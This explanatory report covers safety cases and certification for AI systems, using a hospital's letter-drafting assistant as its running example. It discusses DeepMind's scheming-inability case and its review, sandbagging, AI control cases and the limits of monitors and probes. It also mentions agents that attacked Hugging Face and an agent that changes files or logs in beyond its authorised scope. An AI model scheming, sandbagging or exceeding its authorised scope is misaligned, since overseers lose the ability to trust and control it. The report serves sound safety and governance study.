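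If the hospital knows each check's miss rate but not how the misses overlap, it can conclude only that at most 1 per cent of leaks get past both, which is no better than one check alone. To claim a lower rate, it has to run both checks on the same planted leaks and count how many get past both. It would need about 600 planted leaks with no joint miss to show a joint rate below 1 in 200 at 95 per cent confidence, and about 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. The planted leaks would have to include misfiled documents.

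Barrett and colleagues found the same weakness in a case they drafted for a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write software for its robots. Several tools check the agent's code, and the case assumes that they miss different faults because the company chose them to be diverse. If they all miss the same faults, several tools catch no more than one would. If the agent helped write the tools, they could miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. So the hospital should not have the assistant's model write the filter.

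Adding risks is safer than multiplying them, because where any one of several failures would cause harm, the total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks, whether or not they are independent. RobotCorp's case allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. It assigns half of this to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The draft assigns the entire quarter for scheming to harm through the robots' software. This leaves nothing for harm the agent does directly to the company's systems, though Barrett and colleagues note that they had not finished dividing the allowance.

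Software can do some of this bookkeeping. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes attaching each safety result to a particular version of a component and applying fixed rules when components are combined. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the combination receives the lower score. This rule can overstate robustness, although Zhao calls it conservative. If the scores are shares of inputs on which each model is right, and the system needs both to be right, it could succeed on as few as 40 per cent of inputs, because the models may fail on different inputs. If one right answer is enough, it succeeds on at least 80 per cent. An automatic rule therefore has to reflect how the components work together.

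### DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind claimed in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. This kind of argument, called an inability case, avoids the harder task of showing that the model has no harmful aims.

The argument has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, the ability to know its own circumstances and use that knowledge. In the second, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both branches are right, the top claim follows. DeepMind based the first branch on published research and its own threat analysis, and the second on tests with simplified tasks.

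Six outside reviewers examined the case for about a day a week over three months and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026). They praised DeepMind for stating its argument openly, publishing its tests and listing some defeaters itself. But they found gaps in both branches and in the definition of the claim.

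The first branch depends partly on the premise that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no case studies or formal threat analysis supporting this premise, and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change, even though nobody used exceptional stealth.

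The CrowdStrike example is a serious problem for the premise. An AI system with harmful goals could submit a change that looked like an honest mistake, and it might need to deceive its overseers only once. The Knight Capital example is weaker because DeepMind had not defined severe harm and the loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

For the second branch, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the dangerous abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in deployment, where it might have additional tools and a longer memory. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The reviewers decided against publishing numerical scores because the likelihoods were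 too subjective and the tests overlapped, so multiplying their scores would have counted some of the evidence twice.

The reviewers also could not tell what the case covered. DeepMind wrote that it applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether "the model" included tools and memory. DeepMind also did not state under what conditions the case would stop being valid, although it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers want to improve.

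The review is harsh in places. The reviewers judged the case as support for a deployment decision, although they did not know whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. They wanted proof that the model was not sandbagging, which probably nobody could have supplied. They also objected that the "or" in the second branch departs from their preferred notation, though the logic is sound. But the problem with the first branch doesn't depend on these criticisms, because better tests of stealth would not help if severe harm doesn't require stealth.

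Barrett and colleagues add that the argument was really a control case, one in which safeguards around a model prevent harm even if the model is misaligned. DeepMind assumed its own oversight of Gemini, which customers don't get when they buy the model. RobotCorp, which treats a loss of more than $10 million as unacceptable, would also gain little from a claim about losses above $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues want developers to give customers a safety case for the model as a component, including the conditions under which it holds, and a hospital that rents a model would need one too.

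### From deployment back to training

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI usually start too late. In most, developers argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because they tested it and found no unacceptable behaviour. Aircraft engineers go beyond test results and also cite the design decisions that removed hazards or made them less likely. They then keep the case up to date until the aircraft is retired.

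A safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. In one published template, evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient, so readers cannot see which assumption to challenge. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised the whole approach for its effect on people's thinking and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

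Their own example follows two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, through development, deployment and later monitoring. It shows the structure of a safety case well but is not a case for any real system. Its top claim, that a "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", includes no version, use or probability. They also suggest that a developer could accept the scheming that remains after special training (under 1 per cent in one set of tests) as a residual risk. Since the model often suspected that it was being tested, the statement of residual doubt should cover the measurement as well as the risk.

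OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

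The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover containment, monitoring, and training that makes misbehaviour less likely. Developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat, track whether models recognise tests, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

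Giving each manager a veto protects against one overconfident colleague, but the vetoes are not independent. If three managers rely on the same monitoring report, an error in it can mislead all of them, and all three work for a company that wants the run to continue. Outside reviewers, like those who examined DeepMind's case, would reduce this problem. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, while Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a system's life into separate cases. A decision about what to reward in training can determine which behaviour testers must look for months later.

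OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to release. In December its leaders proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not specify how to enforce this or what role governments would play.

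### What the decision-maker has to understand

Someone still has to read the safety case and decide whether to approve it. Barrett and colleagues worry that this person may approve it without understanding it, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even if nobody has thought them through. They propose that decision-makers state what they understand about the case in a form that others can test.

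The hospital's medical director, for example, would have to understand four things:

- the safety case itself;
- the system and its surroundings, including who reads the drafts;
- the decision and what happens if it is wrong;
- why this is the right decision to consider, when the hospital could, say, use templates without a language model.

For each of these, the director should be able to reason through the argument, explain it in plain words, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. An examiner could test prediction by asking, "What happens to the claim if the maternity ward starts using the assistant?", and could test whether the director can challenge an argument by presenting a plausible but flawed one written by an AI.

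The director does not have to follow every calculation. Barrett and colleagues allow "warranted deference", in which the decision-maker understands what part of the case a result supports and gives good reasons for trusting the person who produced it. If a statistician approved the result, the director would still have to explain why the statistician is competent to judge this kind of test and say whether anyone independent checked the work.

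Every safety case also contains simplifications. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is not literally true but is true enough for its purpose and makes the important structure easier to see. The hospital's assumption that its test drafts are independent is one example. Suppose 300,000 drafts include 1,500 pairs about the same patient. In the worst case, each pair counts as one test, which leaves 298,500 tests and hardly changes the bound. But if every patient appears twice, only 150,000 independent tests may remain. The bound would then double to 1 in 50,000, and the independence assumption would no longer be true enough to use.

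The director keeps a register of whatever they do not understand. For each entry, they ask how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on it.

| Item | Understanding | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the network chooses each word | None | No, if the case rests on measured outputs | Record it and proceed |
| How the statistician corrected for leaks the oracle misses | Its purpose only | Yes | Defer to the statistician and give reasons |
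| Whether the filter and the probe miss the same leaks | Partial | Yes | Test them together before deciding |

The first row shows how this differs from understanding the network. A director could understand the decision well without knowing anything about attention heads, while an interpretability researcher could explain one of the model's circuits in detail and not know that the filter treats misfiled documents as trusted. But the answer in the first row would change if the hospital dropped its other checks because the probe found nothing. The decision would then depend on whether the probe measures the right thing inside the network, and the director would need to understand that or have good grounds for trusting somebody who did. Those grounds would be hard to find, because probes have performed unevenly on new kinds of lies.

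Barrett and colleagues have not tested the method on a real decision. In their trial, four team members spent 12 weeks playing the experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, with support from the method's developer. They had no real evidence about the company's new controls, so they could not assess how much doubt would remain. They also wrote tests of the decision-makers' understanding but never ran them. A second exercise only sketched how the method might apply to the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

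The trial helped the participants improve their plans. They started with a proposal to use the agent throughout the company, found defeaters they could not answer, and ended with a decision on whether to fund better controls for a narrower use. They examined four simplifications from DeepMind's argument, such as treating an AI system's stealth as equal to a human's. None was true enough. Three became defeaters, and the participants had already replaced the fourth. A comparison with guidance on disloyal employees also showed that they had overlooked the possibility of the agent manipulating staff.

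This is reasonable evidence that the method helps people find gaps in a draft. Whether it leads to better decisions is unknown, because the same small team built the case, played the decision-makers and judged the result. Deference could also weaken the method in a large organisation. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each could sign an honest statement even if the engineers had misunderstood the system.

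## Issue the certificate and decide when it lapses

A certifier who accepts the hospital's safety case has to condense it into a certificate that people can use without reading the case. A ward manager should be able to tell from it which letters it covers, and an engineer should be able to tell whether an update ends it. A short version might look like this:

| Entry | Draft for the hospital's assistant |
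|---|---|
| System | Release 1.0: model weights, standing instructions, software that fetches records, settings for picking tokens, outgoing filter and leak probe, each identified by a hash |
| Property | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 drafts that reach a clinician contain another patient's name, date of birth, address, telephone number or hospital number |
| Operating domain | Discharge and referral letters in English that the hospital's clinicians request for one patient at a time |
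| Evidence | No leak found in 357,000 sampled drafts, of which about 36 concerned twins; the oracle found 90 of 100 planted leaks; overall confidence 90 per cent |
| Tools and their qualified uses | The oracle counts leaks in test drafts. The probe picks drafts for clerks to reread, and a low score is not evidence that a draft is clean |
| Exclusions | Descriptions that identify somebody without a listed identifier; deliberate attempts to extract records; medical accuracy; hidden objectives; what the model's supplier does with the data |
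| Responsible bodies | The certifier, for the decision; the hospital's medical director, for use within the operating domain |
| Expiry | Twelve months after issue, or at the first change that the certifier has not approved |
| Suspension and withdrawal | Suspension at the fifth confirmed leak within twelve months; withdrawal if the evidence proves false or the hospital conceals a leak |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so an engineer can check that the hospital is still running the files the testers examined.

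The certificate's confidence level is 90 per cent instead of 95 because the leak rate and the oracle's detection rate are both estimates. The testers could keep the combined risk at 5 per cent by allowing 2.5 per cent for each estimate, but they would then need about 448,000 clean drafts, more than a year of letters.

### What existing laws certify

Conformity assessment under the European Union's AI Act checks a high-risk AI system against general requirements in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Many of these requirements concern how the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, builds and documents it. The Act sets no figure comparable to 1 leak in 100,000, so the provider or a technical standard has to supply one.

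The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who does the checks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of these rules and added a ban. The table compares the EU rules with California's SB-53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models.

| Rule | What it requires | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| EU, biometric systems | Compliance with the general requirements | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has authorised |
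| EU, other listed uses, such as recruitment | Compliance with the general requirements | The provider |
| EU, AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same requirements, checked as part of the product's usual assessment | Whoever the product's own law requires, sometimes the manufacturer |
| EU, ban on certain sexual imagery | Adequate safeguards against a named outcome | Nobody in advance; authorities can act afterwards |
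| California SB-53 | Disclosure and incident reports | The developer |

None of these rules requires mechanistic evidence such as a probe or circuit, although a provider could presumably include some in its documents. Seth and Sankarapu point out that Article 14 of the AI Act requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but does not specify how closely an explanation must match the model's computation. A picture highlighting the words that appear to have influenced an answer most could technically satisfy this requirement, even if it poorly explained how the model reached that answer.

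Most of the EU requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider can therefore avoid an assessment for years by not significantly changing an old system's design, even if the system comes to have entirely different users.

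The hospital's assistant might not need a conformity assessment. AI built into a medical device counts as high-risk only if, among other things, it is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Drafting letters sounds like user assistance, but a letter that omits a drug allergy could kill someone. If the assistant falls outside the Act's high-risk rules, the hospital's certificate would be voluntary.

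The ban comes closest to a named safety property. It applies from 2 December 2026 and covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the European Union, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from generating the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that it will. Testers can check for such material, but the law does not set a maximum rate, and a provider doesn't need a certificate before it sells the system.

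California came close to requiring outside assessment. According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included third-party safety determinations. Its successor, SB-53, still deals with catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure and incident reports. Seth and Sankarapu think Singapore's AI Verify matches claims to evidence better. It connects general principles to tests and questionnaires, and tests can settle many of its claims, but it does not settle claims about deception or hidden objectives.

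### What an assessor can see

An outside assessor can confirm a claim only with enough access to the system. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, treat access and verification as separate abilities. They list verifying a model's properties, and making audits themselves verifiable, among the problems nobody has solved. They also note that broad access can conflict with security. The hospital's evidence requires four levels of access:

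| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Outputs for inputs of the assessor's choice | The leak rate |
| Outside-the-box | Documents on how the developer built and tested the system | Whether the training data included patients' letters |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Bounds on short answers to a fixed prompt |
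| White-box | Weights and activations | The probe, interventions, and comparisons before and after training |

Seth and Sankarapu applied a scale with these levels to the 21 governance instruments they reviewed. For each one, they estimated the level of access its claims depend on and the highest level outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They call the difference the audit gap. All seven instruments they discuss in detail had one. SB-53 had the worst rating because its claims about catastrophic capabilities would require evidence from inside the model, and outside assessors mostly see only outputs.

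These ratings are partly judgements about what access an assessor should be able to get. They were checked against the primary legal text for only four of the 21 instruments and rely on secondary sources for the rest. The general finding is plausible, but a certifier should not treat a single rating as a reliable reading of the law it covers.

An assessor does not need a copy of the weights to test them. In the pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose, the assessor works in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs agreed calculations on the weights without revealing them. The assessor tries to reproduce three results:

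1. A probe predicts the behaviour in question with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
2. Disabling certain components changes the model's refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
3. The probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.

An independent body sets these minimums, so the developer and the assessor cannot agree on lower ones. The assessor has a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a high-end processor, and publishes the outcome even if the results do not reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller interventions are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of checks is not yet feasible for models above 405 billion.

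The design has two weaknesses. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a probe could reach 0.95 and still miss most cases at the threshold in use. The assessor also follows the developer's published code, so would repeat any mistake in it, such as the threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found. An assessor should write at least part of the analysis independently.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), two of whom also wrote the pilot proposal, argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that developers should design models for inspection from the start, for example with unalterable logs that link each output to the circuits behind it. Private certifiers, insurers and buyers could then demand this evidence even where the law does not. They concede that mechanistic methods do not yet scale to the most advanced models, and warn of "explanation theater", convincing accounts that fail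 under scrutiny. A hospital that demanded such logs now would probably receive some, but would have no good way to tell whether they were right.

EU law will give some buyers more access. A company that turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one becomes the new provider. The original provider must then give that company technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allow targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital should look for such a statement before it builds on a rented model.

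### Independence and competence

A developer often chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Under European Commission rules for biometric systems, the provider may usually choose any notified body. The Omnibus improves on this for some systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. Where the law requires an outside assessment of these systems, the Commission assigns it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the fee, but the assessor has less to fear from displeasing the provider because the Commission assigns the work and can dismiss the assessor immediately if the work is inadequate.

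Independence is of little use if the assessor does not understand the system. The European Union now authorises notified bodies for particular types of AI, with separate codes for text-processing machine learning, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. Experience with software that sorts emails would not by itself qualify a body to assess the hospital's assistant. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them for now, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

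The codes do not cover interpretability. If a certificate relies on a probe, the certifier needs someone to judge how the engineers trained it, a statistician to judge its error rates, and a clinician to judge the labels. None of them should have helped build the assistant or the probe.

An independent and competent assessor can also lack permission to test. *Silent Updates* found that six of nine AI providers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage outside evaluation. It recommends legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Until such protection exists, the hospital's contract should give its assessor an explicit right to test the model and publish the results.

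A developer can also refuse to release its own model. For example, a company might shelve a new AI agent after finding in internal tests that it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent with permission to correct one file might also change another, or log in to a different computer.

Staying within the authorised scope is a named safety property. The company's refusal to release the model on these grounds is more credible than an approval would be, because it goes against the company's commercial interest. But it is not independent certification, because the company built and tested the model, made the decision itself, and could reverse it without anyone else's consent. A certifier would need a written definition of the scope, a maximum rate of violations, and test results that an outsider could check. Customers would need that evidence more if the company later released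 a corrected version than they did for the refusal.

### Whether the certified system is the one in use

A sound assessment doesn't help a customer who receives a different system. All nine providers in *Silent Updates* offer model names with a date or version, and seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated in a form that customers can request, though some of its published results come from other internal versions. No provider gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report. One author scored the providers and another checked the evidence, so a second rater might score some of them differently.

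A model's name can stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own service does not apply. The host Together AI discloses that it runs an open-weight OpenAI model with compressed weights, while Groq, another host, does not disclose what precision it uses.

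Replicate, a company that hosts models, partly solves this by identifying each version with a hash and keeping old versions available. An assessor can record the hash during testing and request the same version a year later. The hospital would still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash. The hospital would also need hashes for its own standing instructions, filter and record software, because a change to any of these can cause a leak even if the model stays the same.

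### Changes that invalidate the evidence

A change to the system affects some evidence more than the rest. The engineers verified the filter without relying on the model, so that evidence survives a new model. The other evidence depends more closely on the model:

| Change | Sampled drafts | Bounds on short answers | Filter | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Repeat | Repeat | Still valid | Requalify |
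| Compressed weights | Repeat | Repeat | Still valid | Requalify |
| New standing instructions | Repeat | Repeat | Still valid | Retest |
| New tool, such as a search of other hospitals' records | Repeat | Repeat | Check that the list of permitted names is still right | Retest on drafts that use the tool |
| New users, such as the maternity ward | Add their letters | Add their records | Check the exceptions for mothers' names | Retest on their letters |

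Fine-tuning and compression change the weights the probe depends on. Compression is easy to overlook because engineers intend it to save money without changing behaviour. An average accuracy test could easily miss a rise in the leak rate from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 50,000. If the user population changes, the old evidence remains valid for the old users, so the certifier can restrict the certificate to them until new tests are complete.

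Repeating the test doesn't always require another 357,000 drafts. If a certifier has strong evidence, and not just the developer's confidence, that a new version is no worse than the old one, it can give some weight to the old results, as Zhao and colleagues did for self-driving cars.

Laws are vague about which changes require a new assessment. European Commission rules require one after a "substantial modification". They exempt changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, if the system continues to learn in use. *Silent Updates* criticises terms of this kind because they rarely come with a measurable threshold. It proposes three triggers instead:

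- A **capability trigger** requires a full re-evaluation if scores on a set of tests shift beyond a limit, refusals change significantly or a new dangerous ability appears.
- A **drift trigger** requires updated documentation if answers to a large set of fixed prompts change by more than a set amount.
- A **component trigger** requires disclosure whenever the provider changes a part such as the standing instructions, a filter, a tool or the software that routes requests to models.

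The hospital should be stricter about components and retest before any changed part goes into use. It could apply the drift trigger by running the same 1,000 requests every night. These would be too few to measure leaks, because even if the leak rate rose tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a night's drafts would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. But changes in wording, length or refusals could reveal that the supplier had altered the model, and the hospital could then stop and investigate. It should replace some of the requests regularly, because a supplier could keep the answers to a known set stable while other answers change.

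The probe needs its own triggers for requalification. The engineers should requalify it after any change to the weights, the layer it reads or the alarm threshold. They should also requalify it if clerks find leaks that the probe scored as safe, or if anyone has used its score to train or select a new version of the assistant. If the probe fails, the hospital can keep the certificate only if the remaining evidence supports the claim.

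### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

A certificate should expire even if nobody changes the system, because the hospital using it changes. Departments move, patients' records grow longer, and clinicians may read drafts less carefully after months without an error. A year is a reasonable period because the hospital would collect about 400,000 new letters by then, enough for a new test. A system that its owners update every week would need a shorter period or continuous testing.

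Leaks in service can end the certificate sooner. The draft certificate suspends use at the fifth confirmed leak within twelve months. If leaks occur independently and clinicians report all of them, this rule would work as follows:

| True leak rate | Expected leaks a year | Chance of suspension within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 2 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 37% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 8 | 90% |

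A lower limit would catch bad systems sooner but suspend more good ones. The rule also depends on how many leaks clinicians report. If they report only half, an assistant that leaks at twice the permitted rate has a 37 per cent chance of suspension in a year. The hospital could measure reporting by putting the names of invented patients into a few drafts, with software that removes them before any letter goes out. If clinicians notice only half of these names, the certifier should lower the limit.

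During a suspension, the certifier finds out whether the leaks share a cause. If all five came from misfiled documents, better filing and a new test might be enough to restore the certificate. The certifier should withdraw the certificate, regardless of the number of leaks, if the hospital concealed a leak, the supplier replaced the model without notice, or the test results turn out to be wrong.

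The hospital must also be able to manage without the assistant. If it has dismissed the secretaries who typed the letters, a suspension could delay thousands of discharge letters, and the certifier would be under pressure to keep a faulty system running. Before issuing the certificate, the certifier should ask the hospital to switch the assistant off for a day and show that its letters still go out.
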